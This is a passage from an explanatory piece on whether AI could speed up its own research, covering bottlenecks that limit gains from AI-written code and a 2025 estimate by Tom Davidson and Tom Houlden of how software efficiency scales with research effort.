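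Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was writing about 90 per cent of the code on many of Anthropic's teams. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, a model that does all of it instantly will only double her speed, because she still has to choose experiments, wait for the computers to run them and work out what the results mean.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden studied what would happen if AI could do all of this research itself. They estimated how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If that number is above one, software could keep improving faster and faster even without more computers, at least until it approached some limit. Their central estimate was 1.2, but they thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was plausible.
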